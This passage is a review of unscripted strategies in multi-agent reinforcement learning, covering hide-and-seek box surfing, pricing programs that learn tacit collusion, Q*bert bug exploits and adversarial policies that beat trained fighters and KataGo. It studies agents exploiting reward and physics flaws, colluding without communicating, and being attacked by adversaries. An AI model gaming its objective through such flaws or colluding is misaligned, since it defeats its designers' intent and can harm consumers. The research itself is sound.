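# Unanticipated emergent strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

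## Learning agents and what counts as an unanticipated strategy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They sometimes learn behaviour that nobody programmed. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which a seeker learned to climb onto a box and ride it to its opponents' shelter. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated market in which two pricing programs with no means of communicating learned to keep their prices well above the competitive level. Riding the box relied on a quirk of the simulated physics and surprised the game's designers, whereas scholars had worried for years about high prices of this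 kind, which didn't depend on a flaw. Distinguishing such cases requires some terms from machine learning and game theory.

### Learning alone and learning together

In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation and acts. Most of the agents discussed here also learn from the results. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and is usually a table or a neural network. Training tends to start from a policy that picks actions more or less at random. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The designer writes the reward and the algorithm, and training produces the policy.

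Reward often arrives late. A chess program may receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing at all until the game ends, so the algorithm has to work out which of many moves deserved the credit. For this reason agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At δ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts nine tenths as much as the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. Economists use the same discounted sum to describe how a firm weighs later profit against present profit.

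The theory is fairly well developed for a single agent. If the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each result, the agent's old experience stays valid. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation, then converges on the best policy under certain conditions. Calvano and colleagues point out that there is no such general guarantee when several Q-learning agents play one another. Their play may never settle, and if it does, they may not have found their best policies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) makes the broader point that most results for a single learner fail once two or more agents adapt at the same time.

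They fail because each agent's reward now depends on what all the agents do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose agent A always plays rock. Agent B learns to play paper, which wins as long as A keeps playing rock. But A is learning too, and it keeps losing. Once A shifts towards scissors, playing paper starts to lose, although neither the rules nor B's observations have changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem. A designer might understand the environment completely and still not know what either agent will face in training, because part of what each agent faces is the other's policy.

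The same dependence can drive learning forward. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine a solitary player placing black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones act as barriers and the puzzle becomes Go, which people have been studying for millennia. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Whenever one agent improves, it creates a new problem for the other, and no engineer has to design it.

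The usual way to produce such a sequence is self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for agents that share a learning algorithm but have separate policies. Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always of about the right strength. TD-Gammon, which learned this way in the 1990s, was the first backgammon program to compete with human experts.

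Self-play does not always make agents stronger, though. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, agents can cycle through the same strategies forever, and even in richer games, an agent that forgets its old policies may start losing to an earlier version of itself that it used to beat. Leibo and colleagues note that successful systems therefore train against many varied older versions. They expect self-play to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies. In Go, it kept producing new play for much longer. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard sequences of human experts, and later dropped some of them in favour of its own variations.

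### Unscripted, unpredicted, unforeseen

Calling a strategy "unanticipated" can involve up to three separate claims, and a case can support one without the others. The first is that the strategy was unscripted, meaning the designers did not program it, demonstrate it or reward it directly. The second is that it was unpredicted, meaning the designers did not expect it before the run. The third is that no one else had predicted it, including people working in other fields or earlier decades.

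In the test for unscripted behaviour, a behaviour is "directly" rewarded only if it appears in the formula for the reward. The word is needed because a reward for winning indirectly rewards everything that helps to win, so without it no successful behaviour would count as unrewarded. In hide-and-seek, the reward depended on who could see whom, with a penalty for straying too far from the play area, and agents earned nothing for touching a box. In the simulated market, each program's reward was its profit. Anyone with access to the formula can check whether a behaviour was directly rewarded, so this is the easiest of the three claims to verify.

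It is harder to establish what the designers expected, since the evidence is mostly their own word. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from people who evolve programs by mutation and selection. Lehman and colleagues explain that programmers can be surprised by their own programs because of a well-known result of computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they admit that this makes it a fact about the experimenter. They also warn against hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and ask readers to trust experimenters' reports of their own surprise.

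Few teams publish their predictions before a run, and a surprising result makes a better story than an expected one. An account that separates what the team expected from what it did not therefore deserves more weight than a general claim of surprise. The hide-and-seek researchers gave such an account. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, they had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, but not that seekers would ride boxes. Fort building was therefore anticipated, even though it was not scripted.

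Dated documents can show whether outsiders anticipated a result. Calvano and colleagues stress that their pricing programs were "not designed or instructed to collude", which makes the high prices unscripted. But outsiders had already raised the possibility that algorithms might collude. The paper cites a scholarly debate on the subject that goes back at least to 2016, and papers that the Canadian and British competition authorities issued in 2018. The result can't have been a complete surprise to the team either, because they had built the market to find out whether collusion would appear.

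### Flaws that a lone agent can find

Much unscripted behaviour arises with only one learning agent. In a case that Lehman and colleagues record, a team at the University of Freiburg trained a program to play the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. The team used evolution strategies, a method that searches for better policies through random variation and selection. It works differently from most reinforcement learning, but the task is the same: to turn screen images into actions that raise the score. The program found two bugs. In one, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and collected the points for the kill. The game failed to deduct a life, so the program could repeat this until time ran out. In the other, it completed the first level by a particular sequence of moves, after which the platforms blinked and the game did not advance, but the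 program gained points rapidly for as long as it kept moving. The best recorded score for such programs rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

One program found two unscripted strategies in the same game, but only one was new. Players already knew about the bug with the enemy. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug with the blinking platforms, though people had played the game for decades.

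Both are exploits, strategies that gain reward through a flaw in the environment or in an opponent. Unpredicted strategies can also be legitimate, and Lehman and colleagues keep a separate category for legitimate solutions that the experimenters had thought impossible or had not thought of. The enemies in Q\*bert do not learn. The flaw was in the game's code from the beginning, any sufficiently persistent searcher could have found it, and repairing the code would remove the strategy.

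Other outcomes arise only because several agents adapt to one another. Box riding is a mixed case because the physics allowed it from the start, but it became worth learning only after the hiders started locking the ramps away. In the simulated market, prices stayed high even though each seller could gain in the short run by undercutting the other, and there was no flaw in the simulation to fix. Game theorists had explained how this can happen long before anyone trained a pricing program.

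### Two sellers and a threat

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or low price at the same time and earn the following profits. The first number in each cell is the seller's profit and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **Seller prices low** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

In a single round, if the rival prices high, the seller earns 10 by pricing low and 8 by pricing high. If the rival prices low, the seller earns 5 by pricing low and 2 by pricing high. Pricing low earns more either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both sellers price low and earn 5.

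This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A seller that raised its price alone would fall from 5 to 2. The game has no other equilibrium, because either seller can gain 2 by cutting its price when both price high, and the higher-priced seller can gain 3 by cutting its price when only one does. The sellers earn 10 in total at the equilibrium, compared with 16 if both priced high. Economists call a price above this one-shot equilibrium supracompetitive.

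The same two sellers now meet round after round, with no fixed end. Each prices high as long as both have always priced high, and prices low forever after either one undercuts. A seller tempted to undercut has to compare the profit from continuing to price high with the profit from undercutting once and then facing low prices forever.

Keeping the price high: 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting now: 10 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 10 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

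Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that the seller does at least as well by keeping its price high when 8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 5δ. The right-hand side simplifies to 10 − 5δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 0.4. Undercutting earns the seller 2 more in the current round but 3 less in every later round, and the gain and loss balance at a discount factor of 0.4. At δ = 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 16 and undercutting is worth 15. At δ = 0.3, the values are about 11.4 and about 12.1.

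A threat to retaliate against undercutting works only if it meets two conditions, according to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003). The retaliation must cost the undercutter enough to deter undercutting, and the firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate when the time comes. Permanent low prices meet the second condition here because they are the equilibrium of the single round. Once both sellers charge the low price, neither gains by returning to the high price alone.

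A milder threat can also work if the sellers are more patient. Suppose both sellers price low for one round after an undercut and then return to high prices. The undercutter gains 2 and then loses 3 in the next round only, so deterring the undercut requires 3δ ≥ 2, or δ of at least two thirds.

Both thresholds are easy to meet in practice. Ivaldi and colleagues convert the discount factor into an interest rate R by the formula δ = 1 / (1 + R), so a discount factor of 0.4 is equivalent to interest of 150 per cent per round. A shop that revises its prices every week is far less impatient than that. Extra competitors matter more. In their base case, where all firms sell an identical product and an undercutter captures the whole market, the threshold for n firms is 1 − 1/n, so it rises from one half with two firms to two thirds with three.

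Economists use "tacit collusion" to mean high prices that rest on such expectations, without any agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that the term is slightly misleading, since tacit collusion "need involve no communication between the parties" and need not be collusion in the legal sense. It is also only one possible outcome, because two sellers that price low in every round are in equilibrium too, however patient they are. Theory does not predict which equilibrium a given market will reach.

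The sellers in the calculation know the profit table and understand the threat. A learning program starts with neither and would have to discover the threat by trial and error while its rival is also changing. High prices do not prove that it has succeeded, since two programs may stay at 8 and 8 simply because they have not discovered that undercutting pays 10. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments keep the price up, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to find the profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues maintain that their programs had learned to punish, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of Q-learning sellers, disputes that the learned responses work as threats.

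## Hide-and-seek: tool use and physics exploits

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a hide-and-seek game to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. In earlier studies of tool use, designers had rewarded agents for handling the tools. Baker's team rewarded only hiding and finding, and left boxes and ramps in the game for the agents to use or ignore.

### The arena and the reward

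The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Each game has a new random layout of fixed walls and rooms. At every step, an agent can move, grab the closest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

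A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward. After that, each hider receives +1 for each step all the hiders are out of sight and −1 for each step a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10.

This formula has no term for boxes or ramps. A hider that drags a box across the arena benefits only if the box later blocks a seeker's view, perhaps a hundred steps on. The agents can in principle learn from such distant rewards, because at their discount factor of 0.998 a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 82 per cent of an immediate one. Finding the right actions is harder, since very few random sequences of grabbing, dragging and locking produce a shelter.

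All the agents shared one neural network and learned by self-play, each acting on its own observations. An agent could see objects and other players only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked its view. A second network, the critic, helped during training by predicting future reward from the state of the whole arena.

### Six stages

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to use the preparation phase to shut themselves in a fort, which they built by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Seekers cannot see through boxes or move ones that the hiders have locked, so better chasing no longer helped. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and drop inside.

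Loose ramps had become a danger to the hiders. After only about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase, lock them there and build their fort at a safe distance.

That brought training to around 110 million games. Baker and colleagues write that they had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and according to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages had surprised them. In the fifth stage, at about 380 million games, seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort, which the team called box surfing. By about 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes as well as the ramps before building.

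Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told the news site Inverse that box surfing was probably what had surprised the team most (Benson, *Scientists have created A.I. bots...*, 2019). OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that there were strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The run took about five days, with around 4,000 games in progress at once. If the team had stopped at the end of the second day, when the agents had learned ramp defence and showed no sign of a new strategy, its forecast would have looked correct.

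The last defence was only partly successful. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned it, probably because one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Because reward may not change direction when a new stage begins, it can't be relied on to identify every stage. The researchers identified the stages by watching games and measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, so where one stage ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement.

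### How an agent rides a box

A person standing on a crate can't move it across the room by gripping it and pulling it forward. To pull forward, the person has to push backward on something, and the only thing to push on is the crate, so the two forces cancel out.

In the simulation, an agent moves by applying a force to its own body, without pushing against anything. This makes no visible difference on the floor, but the agent can apply the same force when it is off the ground. The grab action fastens the agent to the nearest object, even if that object is underneath it. An agent standing on a box can therefore grab the box and move it along with itself.

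Seekers still needed a ramp to climb onto a box. Locking a ramp prevents seekers from moving it, but they can still walk up it. The hiders had left two locked ramps at the edge of the arena, so a seeker only had to bring a box to one of them. While the ramps were loose, seekers had little reason to learn this, since carrying a ramp straight to the fort is simpler. Once the hiders locked the ramps, surfing let a seeker move around and see over the walls at the same time.

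### Tool use, loopholes and faults in the physics

Box surfing was one of several tricks the team had not intended. Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed three more from OpenAI's announcement. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at a certain angle. This exploited the contact physics, the part of the simulator that handles collisions. Seekers found they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

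| Behaviour | Team | What made it possible | Would it work with real objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building forts | Hiders | Movable, lockable boxes | Yes |
| Climbing in by ramp | Seekers | Movable ramps | Yes |
| Locking ramps or boxes away | Hiders | Team locks | Yes |
| Running off behind a box | Hiders | No boundary or penalty in early versions | Yes, in an open field |
| Riding a box | Seekers | Force that acts on an agent off the ground | No |
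| Pushing ramps through the wall | Hiders | Faulty contact physics | No |
| Launching off a wall | Seekers | Collision of agent, ramp and wall | No |

Running away differs from the other tricks because it breaks no law of physics. A hider with a head start and a portable shield would be hard to find on an endless plain. The designers assumed that players would stay in the arena, but the rules didn't require it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, reports that the team fixed this with both walls around the play area and the penalty for leaving. It also reports that hiders would always win with this strategy, whereas according to OpenAI's caption they learned it only "in rare cases". Both can be true if few training runs found the strategy but no seeker could beat it.

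Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where an agent exploits a badly written objective from those where the objective is sound but the agent exploits a weakness in the environment. They place hide-and-seek in the second group. The distinction matters for repairs because a designer who checks only the reward function would miss the force that makes box surfing possible.

After forts, ramps and ramp defence, box surfing was the first strategy in the main experiment that surprised the designers and the first that would not work in a real room. Locking boxes is ordinary tool use, but hiders had no need to lock every spare box until seekers could ride them. The designers had predicted that ramp defence would be the last stage, and they may well have been right for a game whose physics ruled out box surfing, as they thought theirs did.

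Agents can also surprise their designers without exploiting a fault in the physics. In a variant called food protection, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over the middle of an arena with seven elongated boxes. Two seekers earned points by eating the pellets, and three hiders lost the same number. The designers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who couldn't move during the preparation phase, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box and closed the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

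The team called this "completely surprising". It works because two seekers take up far less room than 50 pellets, so a small wall is enough to trap them. The designers had overlooked that hiders could push seekers who were unable to move. Hiders still learned the trap when the team changed the rules. The team had originally penalised hiders for going too close to the walls after the preparation phase. When it removed the penalty, the behaviour appeared in half the training time. When it applied the penalty throughout the game, the hiders took twice as long but learned to push the seekers with a box from further away.

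### What the result depended on

Whether all six stages appeared depended on batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the network. At the default of 64,000 snippets of ten steps each, agents in the timing experiments took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more games than the round figures given for the main run. At 32,000 snippets they needed about as many games but more time. Baker and colleagues write that runs at 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged". OpenAI wrote more cautiously in its announcement that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the number of games allotted, so longer runs might have succeeded.

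The critic's view of the whole arena also mattered. When the critic could see only what the agent saw, training with the same computing budget never got beyond ramp use. Seemingly minor rules had large effects as well. For instance, giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock could greatly increase the number of games needed.

Reaching all six stages also depended on varied layouts. When the program generated the walls at random, all six appeared, even in one-on-one games with seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without interior walls, teams of one to three reached four stages and single players reached only two, with hiders using boxes as portable shields as they ran away. The researchers conclude that randomness helps new strategies emerge. But removing the walls also removes building material. A lone hider can close a gap between walls with a box or two, whereas a shelter in the open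 needs boxes on every side. These runs therefore cannot show whether fewer stages appeared because the layouts varied less or because shelters were harder to build.

The main result comes from only three training runs with different random seeds, but all six stages also appeared in the two simplified settings with random walls and in a version where each agent had its own network. A simpler arena, with one fixed room in a corner, produced the first four stages. Agents could not lock ramps there, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages in a version of this arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp.

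Small changes in the setup could change which strategy the agents learned. In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food that reappeared at random spots in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

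### Curiosity and the transfer tests

Besides competition, researchers can get agents to explore without specific tasks by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations, an approach known as intrinsic motivation or, loosely, curiosity. In the simplest form that Baker and colleagues tried, the reward was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met a situation. The agent therefore receives 0.1 for its first visit and 0.01 for its hundredth.

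The result depended on which features the team used to define a situation. When it used only the positions of boxes on the floor, the agent moved boxes a great deal. When it added their rotation and speed, or used everything that a hide-and-seek player observes, the agents moved boxes much less, probably because almost any activity then led to a new situation. A more elaborate method, which rewards an agent for situations that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better than counting situations defined by everything a player observes. Unlike competing agents, curious agents thus needed a designer to decide in advance which features were interesting.

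This is an advantage for competition, though distance moved is a crude measure because aimless shoving can score as well as building a shelter. The team's broader claim, that competition leads to behaviour people would more readily recognise as purposeful, is based on watching the agents play.

The team devised five tests to evaluate the agents without relying on observation. It trained agents that had already learned hide-and-seek further on these tests, and compared them with curiosity-driven agents given the same training and with agents that started from scratch.

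| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
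| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slower |

The most telling result is in the last row. Agents that had played hundreds of millions of games in which shelters decided the outcome learned to shelter a cylinder no better than beginners, and took longer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", so that further training could not easily separate fort building from the game in which they had learned it. Tests on agents from different stages support this explanation. Memory improved as training went on, and agents from the sixth stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first on lock and return. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, who had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest.

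Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine it was not yet settled whether work of this kind was training agents for one niche or aiming at the ability to solve new problems. On these tests, hide-and-seek had mostly trained agents for a niche. The agents coped with a fourth ramp or a few extra hiders without further training, but these were only variations on the same game.

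### Autocurricula in 2025 and 2026

Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the possible strategies in this arena are limited and "likely will not surpass the six modes". They had been wrong before about which stage would be the last, but they had more reason for confidence this time because the hiders were now locking everything that moved. They suggested that in richer environments an autocurriculum might keep growing in complexity without limit and produce skills useful in the physical world.

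*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) still makes the same case for training agents together: designers can raise the limit on what a lone agent can learn only by writing harder tasks, which takes a lot of work.

The best support for the hope about the physical world comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and a bonus of 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turns. No part of the reward was for speed, overtaking or blocking, but the drones learned all three. In one race with real drones, a drone with a narrow lead swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

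Drones are usually trained alone and rewarded for any progress towards the next gate. Drones trained this way did not complete a single lap when obstacles forced them to fly away from a gate before reaching it. The competitively trained drones won an average of 91 per cent of their simulated races against drones trained by this and two other methods. They also adapted better to real hardware. Their average speed changed by 0.43 metres per second between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 for drones trained alone. So competition can produce physical skills that also work outside the simulator, which the hide-and-seek experiment had not shown. The tactics were not unanticipated, though, because Pasumarti and colleagues set out to see whether they would appear.

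The competitively trained drone struggled against unfamiliar opponents. In three real races against the worst of the rival methods, whose drone flew erratically and beat nobody, it drew every time. It crashed twice while clearly ahead and once in the rush for the first gate.

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already trained on vast amounts of text and images. One hider prepared the scene and then handed over to one seeker. Each saw only first-person images and acted by writing short computer programs. The model's network did not change during the experiment, but after every round of five games, each side reviewed its own attempts and wrote notes for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, after roughly 20 games, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10, after roughly 50. In the 2019 experiment,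 these strategies appeared after 25 million and 100 million games.

Chi and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an efficiency ratio. The 2019 agents had to discover that ramps are for climbing, while the new agents already knew this and had to learn how to do it. They may also have known about the original experiment, which the press covered widely. The new run therefore provides little evidence about whether competition can generate ideas from nothing. The only strategies reported are shelters and ramp use, with no ramp defence or box surfing.

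Transfer looks more promising in research that uses self-play to improve language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on simple two-player text games and found that their general reasoning also improved. Training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept producing gains, as the theory of autocurricula would predict. In *GameSmith* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues then had a language model write 26 new games to add to the original three. One small model's average score on 13 tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 45.5 to 64.9 per cent, with gains even in mathematics, which the games did not include.

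Most of that improvement came from imitating a larger model rather than from an autocurriculum. The larger model played the games against itself without learning from them, and the small model first learned to imitate it, which alone raised the score to 62.5. Self-play then added the remaining 2.4 points. Across the four models tested, the gain from self-play ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points. With an older training method, self-play made two of the four slightly worse.

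Agents can perform better in a group without teaching one another. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents gathered materials and built tools in a shared world. They reached the harder goals more often than a lone agent did because they used crafting tables that others had put down instead of making their own.

The hope of unlimited growth has held up least well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a systematic study which found that language models trained on problems they write themselves normally collapse unless something controls which problems enter the training data and the reward is anchored to something outside the model. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) warns that self-play may merely accumulate "brittle policies or task-specific hacks" unless there is also pressure to build new strategies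 from a small set of reusable skills. Box surfing fits that description because it is useless outside a simulator with this particular fault.

Much of the recent work therefore brings in new challenges from outside. In Li and colleagues' experiments, variety helped. With the amount of training data held constant, the average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23, and a language model that did not play the games created every new family. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) goes further by using a model that can interpret video to choose training tasks. The model watches recordings of agents fighting battles in the strategy game StarCraft and picks the task they should train on next. This worked better than choosing tasks by the usual numerical measures of learning progress, and the recordings were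 crucial to that result. The hide-and-seek team had predicted that watching agents play would become impractical as environments grew. This method gives that job to a model, which also chooses the curriculum that competition was supposed to supply.

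## Simulated fighters and Go programs beaten by strange opponents

Two years before the hide-and-seek experiment, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated bodies to fight one another. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), they wanted to show that simple contests can produce complicated movement, and their fighters learned to duck, feint and head-butt. Other researchers later found that some of these fighters fell over when an opponent lay down in front of them, and then looked for a similar weakness in one of the world's strongest Go programs.

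### Four contests

The fights take place in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for hide-and-seek. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to reach the far side first. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent runs for a line and the other tries to stop it. Sumo is a wrestling match in a round ring, and Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The agents have either a humanoid body with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" body with eight.

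A win is generally worth 1,000 points and a loss costs 1,000. An untrained humanoid can't stand, let alone win, so the team began by also rewarding basic skills such as staying upright and moving forward. At each step, an agent received

αs + (1 − α)R

where s is the reward for basic skills and R is the result of the contest, which counts only at the last step. The weight α fell steadily to 0 over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, only the result mattered.

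Blockers learned to raise an arm, and runners eventually learned to duck under it. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, which misled the goalkeeper. The reward had no term for ducking, head-butting or feinting. It guided goalkeeping more directly, with an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. The team used these bonuses because they made the saves look more realistic. The team was hoping for skilled movement of this kind, so although the moves were clearly unscripted, they may have been predicted.

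Most of the skill came from competition. When Bansal and colleagues kept the reward for basic skills throughout training, wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. These agents lost heavily to agents rewarded mainly for the result of each contest. Some of the skill was also useful outside the contests. In the weakest of five simulated winds, a humanoid wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. But competition can only develop skills that the setting allows. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a large game world for learning agents, calls competition a "curriculum magnifier" rather than a curriculum in itself.

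Agents that always trained against the newest version of their opponent did worst, so the team drew opponents at random from older versions. Agents that trained for a very long time still became good against particular opponents and poor against opponents from other training runs. Training three policies together as a pool helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

### Opponents that win lying down

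Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this tendency to attack trained agents. They froze the trained fighters that Bansal and colleagues had released, so that the fighters still played but no longer learned. They then trained a new agent, the adversary, against one frozen fighter, the victim, rewarding the adversary for wins and penalizing it for losses and draws. The resulting adversarial policy needs to work against only that victim and may fail against all other opponents.

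Freezing the victim removes the moving target problem, because the victim mathematically becomes part of the environment and the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent task. The attackers could see the victim's actions but not the inside of its network. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. The adversary in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either. In Sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents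 did.

A change in scoring made some of these wins possible. Under the original rules, a blocker earned the full reward of 1,000 only if it was still standing at the end, and a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted a win for the blocker whenever the runner failed to reach the line, even if the blocker was lying down, and for a wrestler whose opponent fell untouched. Opponents in the original training therefore had less reason to try lying down or waiting for the other wrestler to fall.

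To find out how the fallen blocker was winning, the team "masked" the runner, replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed reading for a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does far better against the adversary when its view of the opponent is masked, so it must be physically capable of reaching the line. The adversary wins through what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. Masking would be a poor defence, though, because it makes the runner worse against a normal blocker, and the masked runner often loses to one.

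The team tested whether the runner lost simply because it was unused to opponents on the ground, using one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both were unfamiliar, but they won less than 1 per cent of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In Kick and Defend they won between 30 and 50 per cent, so unfamiliarity explains a good deal of the victims' losses there. Random opponents also pushed the victims' networks into internal states almost as unusual as those the adversaries caused. How unusual an opponent was therefore poorly predicted whether it would win.

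The attack was much weaker against ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because an ant-bodied adversary controls only 15 of the numbers its victim observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But an ant is also much harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. A runner retrained on the adversary alone could no longer play well against normal blockers, while one that also met normal blockers kept most of its skill. The team then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. They still lay on the ground, but now they tripped the runner. The retraining had apparently removed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to tripping.

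### A trap for KataGo

None of these fighters was as capable as a person, so their weakness might have come from limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger player, KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

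In Go, the empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. Players call a group dead if it can't escape capture, even while it is still on the board.

The adversary was a smaller network that started from random play and trained only in games against frozen versions of KataGo. It began with early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. It also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position, but they didn't use its weights directly.

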